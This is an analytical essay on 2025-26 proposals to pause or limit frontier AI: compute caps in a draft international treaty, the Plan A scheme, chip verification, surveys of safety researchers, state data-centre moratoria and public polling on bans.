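Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the argument. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, but that this stance may be part of a more plausible view.

Counting future people changes the result. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But future people would also lose if the delay never ended. If superintelligence is necessary for most of what humanity could achieve, a 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent is about as bad, on this view, as a 1% chance of extinction. By this reasoning, a one-year pause seems to do almost no harm, but the permanent worldwide ban that the Act would have American diplomats pursue could be a catastrophe.

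Spending more money could reduce AI risk, as delay could. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a government acting in everyone's interest would pay to have the benefits of advanced AI without the risk. Even if the risk is around 1%, at the very low end of expert estimates, the government in the model would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year, forever. This supports spending far more on safety research, which needn't delay AI development.

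### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. Several apply to the proposals discussed here.

A pause can come too early. If companies had paused for six months in 2023 and learned little, as Amodei would expect, they would have been harder to persuade to pause again in 2026, when there was more to study.

A pause can also move the work elsewhere. The Act would bind American developers from the first day, but it would only require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Casar acknowledged this objection, according to Roll Call, and said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but not a response to the possibility that China continues. A national security exemption would also move work from civilian companies to the military, where outsiders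 see less of it.

Computing capacity and better training methods would also accumulate during a pause. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, three years would multiply it by almost 16, and the first models trained afterwards could be a much bigger jump than any before. If developers also needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, after three years 10^25 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^26 today. Companies could then legally train the models that the pause was meant to prevent. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would apply the limit to smaller companies. Both trends would probably slow during a pause, since companies would have less reason to buy chips and fewer large experiments to learn from, but neither would stop.

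Bostrom's last item is a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban, perhaps without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Congress could guard against this by having the pause expire after, say, eighteen months unless members voted to renew it. Officials who wanted more time would then have to persuade a majority that the first eighteen months had been useful.

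## Worldwide limits on computing power

If one country stops building more powerful AI, others can carry on, so people who want a long halt usually want it to be worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit best known for arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in a couple of years. Their draft answers questions that the *Statement on Superintelligence* left open, including who decides and what happens to countries that refuse.

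### What the draft treaty bans

The treaty counts the compute in each training run. The costs below are based on the same chip speed and price ($2 per chip-hour) as the SB 1047 example.

| Training run | Approximate cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Up to $14,000 | None |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | $14,000 to $1.4 million | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Over $1.4 million | Banned |
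| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Over $140,000 | Banned |

The draft treaty would ban training runs a hundredth as large as those SB 1047 covered, no matter how careful the developer is. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on further training would stop developers from improving them much. A technical body could grant exceptions for safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24.

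Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a model must be to become dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits. These limits are all guesses, since the caps on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

To enforce the cap, governments would have to register and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone could break the ban with an unregistered cluster, but only slowly.

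The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. A country that refused to join couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorization to sell it any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in nearly all modern phones and laptops. If the country worked towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. A single member could strike on "credible evidence", and the council would review the decision.

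The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles give no condition for lifting the ban, though Scher and colleagues suggest some elsewhere in the paper, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They think the halt could last decades. Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to loosen the treaty. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its monitored chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. The treaty is therefore harder to end than the 2023 letter's pause or the Sanders and Casar bill, which Congress could repeal on its own.

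### Why a fixed cap erodes

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after *t* years, a run capped at 10^24 operations can do what originally took 10^24 × 3^*t* operations. Since 3^4.2 is about 100, after 4.2 years a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 10^26 operations when the treaty began.

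Officials could lower the cap, but after 4.2 years it would have to be 10^22, the level at which the draft currently requires only monitoring. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After five years it would be less than a tenth of one H100's computing power, a level that a gaming computer can match.

The threefold figure is an average and may be out of date. By the same 2024 estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If methods now improve at twice the old rate, or ninefold a year, a model that needs 100 times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in 2.1 years. That doubling is close to the acceleration in AI progress that Anthropic reported in August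 2026. But a ban on large training runs would probably slow the discovery of better methods.

Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research as well as training. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since governments would otherwise end up having to monitor home computers. The draft treaty restricts work on:

- ways of training general-purpose AI that make it much more capable or much cheaper to train
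- training methods that spread the work over many small sites or get around the caps
- better AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them

Officials would classify each restricted topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could study controlled topics under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, would stay legal. The paper expresses the hope that harm to fields outside AI would be negligible.

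The hope of slowing only AI is least plausible for chips. Inspectors can tell a finished AI chip from a phone chip, but the same factories and techniques produce both. A method for making smaller transistors would improve AI chips, phones and the computers that forecast the weather, so restricting it would slow progress in all of them. This part of the treaty comes closest to what accelerationists mean by stasis, because it would hold back a technology that most other industries depend on.

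### Plan A's moving limit

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members proposed the 15% cap on research compute, published its own international plan, "AI 2040: Plan A". The plan would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, describes the steps. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and put them in data centres that both countries could audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as capable as the best human experts and use those models to work on alignment.

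| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Fixed caps, which officials can change | A ceiling on ability that rises over time |
| Chips to monitor | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Nearly all AI chips |
| Research | Restricted, with bans on publishing | Companies must publish it, and governments may forbid the use of some methods |
| Open-weight models | Existing ones stay in use | No new ones after 2030 |
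| Other countries | Those that refuse lose access to chips and may face force | Those that join get data centres and a share of the wealth from AI |
| How it ends | The United States and China both agree, perhaps after decades | Superintelligence around 2040, or later if it isn't yet safe |

Plan A aims to use the time quickly because the agreement is not expected to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Like Bostrom, it warns that a slowdown can do harm if it starts too early. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% if Plan A is well executed, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These last three figures are the guesses of one person, who helped write Plan A. But the reasoning is a fair objection to the draft treaty, because a cap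 that stops dangerous training also stops safety researchers from studying more capable models, unless officials grant an exception.

The rising ceiling creates a different danger, because under Plan A countries keep building data centres while companies publish methods that governments then forbid them to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. To address this, Plan A would build America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country could destroy its own chips more easily than defend them, so neither could easily keep them if the deal collapsed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute would be easier to enforce.

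*Introducing Plan A* calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". Even with the plan's slowdown, its author predicts a cure for cancer by 2035 and economic growth above 100% a year, which would be faster progress than most accelerationists expect. If AI turns out to be that powerful, a few years' delay could be a small loss by comparison. If it doesn't, the author says, none of this matters much. But accelerationists would still have to dismantle a worldwide system of chip controls.

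### What inspectors would have to watch

Hodak's objection to Hendrycks's pause was that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reported. Whether he is right depends on how small a training run governments need to detect. Scher and colleagues expect to find large clusters quickly and small ones slowly:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10^24 operations | When governments expect to have registered such clusters |
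|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Large data centres are easy to watch. They use as much electricity as a town, and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. Inspectors could live nearby, as they do at American nuclear plants. The chip supply is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing.

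*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the same writer as *Introducing Plan A*, is the fullest reply to objections like Hodak's. It compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most other people don't notice the rules. The author expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, far less than prices fall each year, and notes that the Trump administration imposed customer checks on some chip sales in January 2026 with little public protest. This answers the objection well for factories and large data centres. Hendrycks's pause covers only the biggest training runs, so at first it would need little more than rules for these sites.

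But the pause would need more monitoring as methods improved. If it banned training runs of 10^26 operations while methods kept improving threefold a year, then after 4.2 years somebody could train an equivalent model in two years on 16 H100s. After 6.7 years, one H100 would be enough. Hodak's objection therefore gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, unless governments also restrict research.

The draft treaty starts to affect ordinary organizations at the level of small clusters. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to register them. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Governments would use sales records, interviews, informants and undercover operations against smugglers. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but in the paper's timetable the smallest take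 until the second year.

The threshold for training runs would cover even more work. Suppose a biotechnology company in Boston spends $20,000 training a model on patient records. The draft treaty would let officials examine its code and data under supervision, and would require both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the run in writing. The technical body could make approval the default for medical work, but the company would depend on that exception. It would also have to use methods from an approved list, so it might have to wait for permission to try a new one.

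### How much inspectors could verify

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to check what its chips are doing, because the treaty restricts training but allows inference, which means running an existing model to answer requests. With present methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and check that the results match. Until better technology exists, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or turn the chips off.

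Secure chips that report their own use would need fewer visits from inspectors. In 2024 other researchers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a capable government, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of little progress. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips remotely. Buterin's hardware pause would give a similar power to any of three international bodies. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman writes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential verification systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or is behind schedule. He adds that each country would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips.

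Some chips would go undetected. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the agreement at around 20%. Tracking chips also gets harder as countries build more of them. Plan A's scenario allows the United States the equivalent of 5 billion H100s in 2032. If inspectors accounted for 99.99% of that, the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would still be missing.

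Cheaters might also combine many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting clusters too small for large training runs, but warns that progress in distributed training could make such exemptions unsafe. So far the danger is modest. The largest successful decentralized run has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of such devices nearly doubled, the plan would tax them or have manufacturers redesign their chips so they couldn't train AI.

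A more serious gap has opened since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to do much AI research. They warned that if models could do that research, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty signed now might therefore need to check what people ask existing models to do, including models that anyone can download. Companies already scan for requests for help with biological weapons, but a request for programming help looks much the same whether the code will improve a hospital database or the next AI model.

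### Watching the researchers

Hodak's phrase describes the draft treaty's research rules better than its chip rules. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

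A few thousand specialists build frontier models today, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a completely different kind of AI. Watching only the specialists wouldn't be enough to prevent that, and if the treaty doesn't prevent it, the treaty could fail even if every data centre complied.

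They compare their rules to American controls on nuclear secrets, which apply even to information that private scientists discover for themselves. But few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to build a bomb, while biologists, engineers and economists use machine learning methods. A ban on publishing a more efficient training method would affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence.

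Plan A accepts a greater risk of cheating to avoid this. It rejects surveillance of researchers and assumes that any secret project will learn the published methods. Governments would decide together which methods companies may not use. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that outsiders would be able to see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see. Companies would lose many of their trade secrets, but scientists wouldn't need permission to publish.

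Plan A would also affect ordinary businesses. If AI made factories grow explosively, governments would confine AI-enabled industry to monitored economic zones and limit how many robots each country could build. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical response, quotes a limit of 80 million American robots in 2032, with permits costing about $200,000 per robot, and expects this to slow growth significantly. These limits would be unnecessary if AI improved industry at an ordinary pace, but the zones are an example of how rules about AI chips can lead to restrictions on the rest of the economy.

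### Who controls the limit

Even perfect inspections would not settle who should control the chips and the monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralized chips and records of what researchers do. They argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and obeys its makers. If it is decades away, people would live with the monitoring for years before the danger existed.

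The draft treaty concentrates power too. The American and Chinese governments could each veto any loosening of its restrictions, so scientists' freedom to study AI in either country would depend partly on the other country's government. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty gives up America's lead in AI. Accelerationists who want democracies to stay ahead of autocracies would object to this even if the inspections harmed nobody's privacy.

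Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish their research and by sharing chips with other countries. Its forecast for 2035 is that about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But it doesn't settle how governments would resolve their disagreements. When this objection was discussed under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a member of the Plan A team called the proposal "relatively structureless" but argued that it would still be a significant improvement on the status quo. Around 2040, if researchers were very certain that AI systems were aligned, governments would also give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, which may not reassure people who distrust the two governments.

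*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* raises a more immediate worry about its author's own side. Plan A would ban new open-weight models and, in exchange, require companies to publish their methods so that others could build comparable ones. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publication requirement.

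## Who supports which measure, and the wider opposition to AI

The draft treaty and Plan A came from two small organizations, but critics often treat proposals like these as the real aim of everyone who works on AI safety. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how many safety researchers and campaigners want each measure. Published surveys leave this unclear because few distinguish between testing models, slowing their development, pausing it and banning it.

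### What the surveys asked

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for AI safety leaders answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future before 2100 was 25%. The survey had no question about whether they wanted a pause or a ban. Respondents chose which kinds of work most needed more money and people, and the leading answers included advocacy, policy, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research. One respondent wanted to list a slowdown or pause as a separate category and give it "much more".

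The attendees' memos are more informative about testing. Attendees widely agreed that companies' current evaluations and safety frameworks were necessary but insufficient, and that voluntary commitments needed independent oversight. But the organizers had invited people from a particular part of the field. One commenter guessed that this part represented about 30% of thinking on catastrophic risk, and another listed groups with different outlooks, including PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people who most want a halt.

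*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports an earlier survey of about 125 alignment researchers that did ask about slowing AI development. Cameron Berg later conceded that one question joined a pause and a dramatic slowdown with "or", so its results couldn't be used to tell supporters of one from supporters of the other. The difference matters in 2026, when Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause.

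*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found that the safety experts interviewed were enthusiastic about evaluations. Asked what mistakes the movement had made, some named its campaign for an "unhelpful pause". They didn't agree on much else, and others complained that it had ignored policy or helped the leading AI companies.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the survey closest to Andreessen's accusation. Only 17% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that safety work "often slows progress and wastes time". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 2.14, while academics and engineers averaged 2.29 and 1.86, though not necessarily in that order. The groups were much further apart on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, where safety researchers averaged 1.57 and both other groups averaged above 3.2. So experts can doubt the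 danger without thinking that safety work holds technology back. But the statement about safety work combines two claims, so someone who thinks it slows progress for good reason might have disagreed.

A better survey would offer a range of measures. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, used a scale from subsidizing superintelligence, through company safety policies and SB 1047, to bans on large training runs. But forum readers who choose to answer a poll aren't a representative sample. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks they see and how they would address them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority.

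### Signatures and platforms

Open letters show how many people will support a text in public. *Pause Advocacy*, from the wiki EA Crux Project, reports that the 2023 pause letter eventually had more than 30,000 signatories and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* more than 700, though it may have counted them at different stages. On its first day, 1,134 people signed the letter on pacing, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list. If this group, nearly a quarter of the total, wanted to hide their names from employers or colleagues, others who agreed may not have signed at all.

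A signature is also weak evidence of what the signer will do. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter, and his company xAI later trained models much more powerful than GPT-4.

Organizations' proposals are more specific than letters, and they also show what each group would leave alone:

| Organization | What it supports | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluations, and outside review of companies' claims about risk | Its reviews set no limit on training |
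| Center for AI Safety | SB 1047, through its sister organization; its head now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs | Existing models and narrow ones |
| AI Futures Project | A ceiling on AI ability that rises until about 2040, with a pause on the way | AI below the ceiling |
| PauseAI | An international treaty to pause the most powerful general-purpose AI | Weaker and narrow AI |
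| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Specialized AI tools |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A worldwide halt that could last decades | Existing models and specific applications, but not research on better AI chips |

Evaluations have the widest support, since even groups that want a halt need tests to decide when it can end. Pacing has substantial support inside the companies, although many signatories asked only for the tools to do it. A conditional pause has committed advocates, but the organized movement is small. PauseAI's American branch had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Support for a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar Act is rarer, because most advocates of a halt attach a condition for ending it. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that only a long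 moratorium may buy enough time, would allow narrow AI in biology and medicine from the start and permit more as researchers learned more.

None of these organizations campaigns to slow technology in general. An accelerationist can fairly criticize the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for proposing limits on chip research, but the other five don't propose such limits.

Prominent people have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In 2024 some safety experts still thought asking for a pause had been a mistake. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted countries could agree on it. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That same month Anthropic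 withdrew its promise to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did. The two positions are compatible because both make restraint depend on others showing restraint too. By November Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause. But nobody has put the same question to similar groups of researchers in 2023 and 2026, so it is unclear how much the views of less prominent people have changed.

### The campaign against data centres

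Much of the opposition to AI in 2026 came from people who had never campaigned about superintelligence and wanted to stop a data centre. In December 2025, more than 200 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on building data centres. Sanders was the first lawmaker to support the demand, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. By June 2026, more than 520 organizations had signed a similar letter. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth among the signers, but no AI safety group. The signers object to fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices, and then to lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. Unions joined the opposition on similar grounds. AAUP, which represents university professors,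 endorsed Sanders's bill alongside a nurses' union and complained that universities were buying AI products with no clear educational use.

States and local governments acted faster than Congress. Fifteen states had bills for a data centre moratorium in their 2025–26 sessions (North Dakota Legislature, 2026), and by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026). New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July. The state had almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026), but requests to connect new ones to its grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts (Linklaters, 2026).

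The measures differ widely in size and length, as lists by The Star (*Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs*, 2026), the Rockefeller Institute (*Updates on the Cloud*, 2026) and McGuireWoods (2026) show:

| Place | What the measure stops | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Approvals above 20 megawatts until October 2027 | The governor vetoed it in April |
| New York | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more, for one year | In force since July 14 |
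| Texas | New grid connections for data centres, until officials finish an audit | The governor ordered it |
| Georgia | Local permits for new data centres until March 2027 | Proposed |
| Virginia | Data centres of 1 megawatt or more | Proposed |
| Wisconsin | Operating existing data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Proposed |

In the November elections, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the number of states at thirteen. Only one town voted in favour of data centres. Ten Ohio communities changed their charters to keep out large ones, several with over 70% of the vote. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine had called for a pause on construction.

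Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger about pollution. Ideology doesn't explain much of this opposition. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans and 44% of moderate Republicans opposed a data centre in their area.

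### What a construction ban stops

The March draft of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows why a moratorium on "AI data centres" restricts ordinary computing too. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", without defining the scale. It also covers any site, whether or not it runs AI, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A bank or film-streaming company with a modern data centre could meet this second test, and would then be unable to upgrade that centre or build a new one. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, according to Nat Purser in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

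The bill would still let companies train frontier models in their existing data centres. If demand kept growing and nobody could build more, a company would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model. A construction ban gives companies a reason to move chips from customers to training, whereas Larsen and Dean's cap on research would move chips towards customers.

Electrical power is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose each AI chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the SB 1047 example. A 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 chips and reach 10^26 operations in 81 days. A developer could stay just under New York's limit and still train a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, while a bigger site that only stored photographs couldn't get its permits. A 15-megawatt expansion in New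 York was exempt, as Rockland County Business Journal (2026) reported, though a local board still ordered a deeper environmental review.

A state ban on building data centres barely slows AI. Andy Masley, who worries about catastrophic risk but has spent over a year correcting false claims about data centres, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be even shorter if companies built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Purser notes that when Singapore paused construction between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building in the rest of the region.

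A national ban would cause a longer delay. Multiplying Narayanan's figure by fifty gives 10 to 21 days, while *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by months. Both figures are guesses. The bill would also forbid exports of hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, to stop companies from moving abroad.

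Before the moratorium can end, Congress must pass laws that provide for government review of AI products, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws must also ensure that new data centres create union jobs, receive no subsidies, and don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they must give nearby communities the power to refuse a data centre. Congress must then expressly end the moratorium. Even a company that proved its models perfectly safe couldn't build until Congress had met the economic and environmental conditions too. The bill fails as a targeted measure against catastrophic risk because of what it restricts, whom it covers and how it ends.

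### How safety advocates reacted

Sanders connects the two causes, though which one he puts first seems to depend on the occasion. His February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, began with land, water and electricity, and Purser infers from a similar ordering of reasons that Sanders mainly opposes local construction. But in March his office introduced the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", and his announcement warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI.

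Most of the debate within AI safety has been between individuals. The LessWrong post favours a treaty that bans superintelligence, with inspections of data centres. Its author doesn't object to stopping AI, but thinks the moratorium would make better laws harder to pass by tying AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing politics. Masley also objects, because he thinks people who believe AI is a useless waste of water won't take seriously the possibility that it is powerful. He would reconsider if the campaign led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

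*Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues that safety advocates may do better to ally with people who hate data centres than to praise data centres while asking for technical regulation. It doesn't defend a moratorium as good policy, but says "bits and pieces" of one could be tolerable to strengthen the alliance.

Many opponents of data centres also have aims beyond limiting technology. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies society's greatest existential risk. It proposes taxing AI computing and developing publicly controlled "Public AI", which would need its own data centres.

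Other groups come closer to what accelerationists fear. An organizer at Food & Water Watch wants time to consider "not how, but if this industry can operate" responsibly. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, a programme of the Post Carbon Institute, proposes a Limits to AI Act that would go further than a temporary halt. These groups address only one industry, but their objections to its energy use could apply to many others.

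### How the wording changes the polls

Americans have become more worried about AI. In June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% were equally concerned and excited. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most people called AI's effect on society mixed. People who want stricter rules for AI may still like using it.

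Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives the pollster offers. In June, the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September, the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, as Common Dreams reported.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | Standards, 78% to 8% |
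| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | Standards, 66% to 21% |
| Support for pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% |

About two-thirds of voters would accept a ban, but only a fifth prefer one, because many people would take a ban over nothing but would rather have safety standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore each cite an accurate figure. The AI Policy Institute's question also made the standards sound attractive by saying they would prevent AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control. The result might have been different if the question had described them as paperwork requirements.

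Support for banning data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre with no special rules for AI, 57% of voters chose the ban. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, and 47% preferred to build. These results are poor evidence that the public wants technology to stop. The November ballots mostly offered a choice between a restriction and nothing, so they probably showed more support for restrictions than they would have if safeguards had been an option.

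General support has also stayed oddly steady as the proposals became more severe. About 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause in 2023, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In 2025, 64% told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In 2026, 68% supported the permanent ban. Different pollsters used different samples, but people may be expressing a general wish for caution rather than judging each proposal's details.

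Advocates can overstate such poll results. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only 5% of respondents supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% included anyone who was undecided or wanted light rules, and some of them may be happy with a race.

These polls show that most voters who are worried about AI prefer to have it with rules when a pollster gives them that option. None of the polls included a question about whether people want less technology in general, so they can't rule out that some people do.

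### When allies' aims count

Being quoted in Sanders's data-centre bill doesn't mean that someone supports it. The bill quotes Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on the dangers of AI, and nobody would conclude that the heads of four AI companies want to stop building data centres. It also quotes the 2023 letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but that isn't a good reason for an accelerationist to hold the people who signed them responsible for the bill.

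People who endorse, help write or pay for a measure can fairly be held responsible for it, including the parts they dislike. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* proposes a bargain that accepts some harm in return for political strength, so its author would have no good defence if a moratorium stopped a hospital's data centre. Safety groups would also deserve blame for the laws that followed if they repeated claims about water use that they knew to be false, though Masley knows of none that do.

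Relying on an ally's popularity is a harder case. Hendrycks cited the midterm elections as a sign that politicians could now discuss a pause, but many voters who restricted data centres were worried about their electricity bills. Critics can reasonably ask him whether he supports the ballot measures and hold him to his answer, though he isn't responsible for them.

The same standard applies to accelerationists. Ruddock says that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale were major donors to Leading the Future, a political fund whose network spent millions on the midterms. They are responsible for what that money paid for, but not for every opinion of the candidates it helped.

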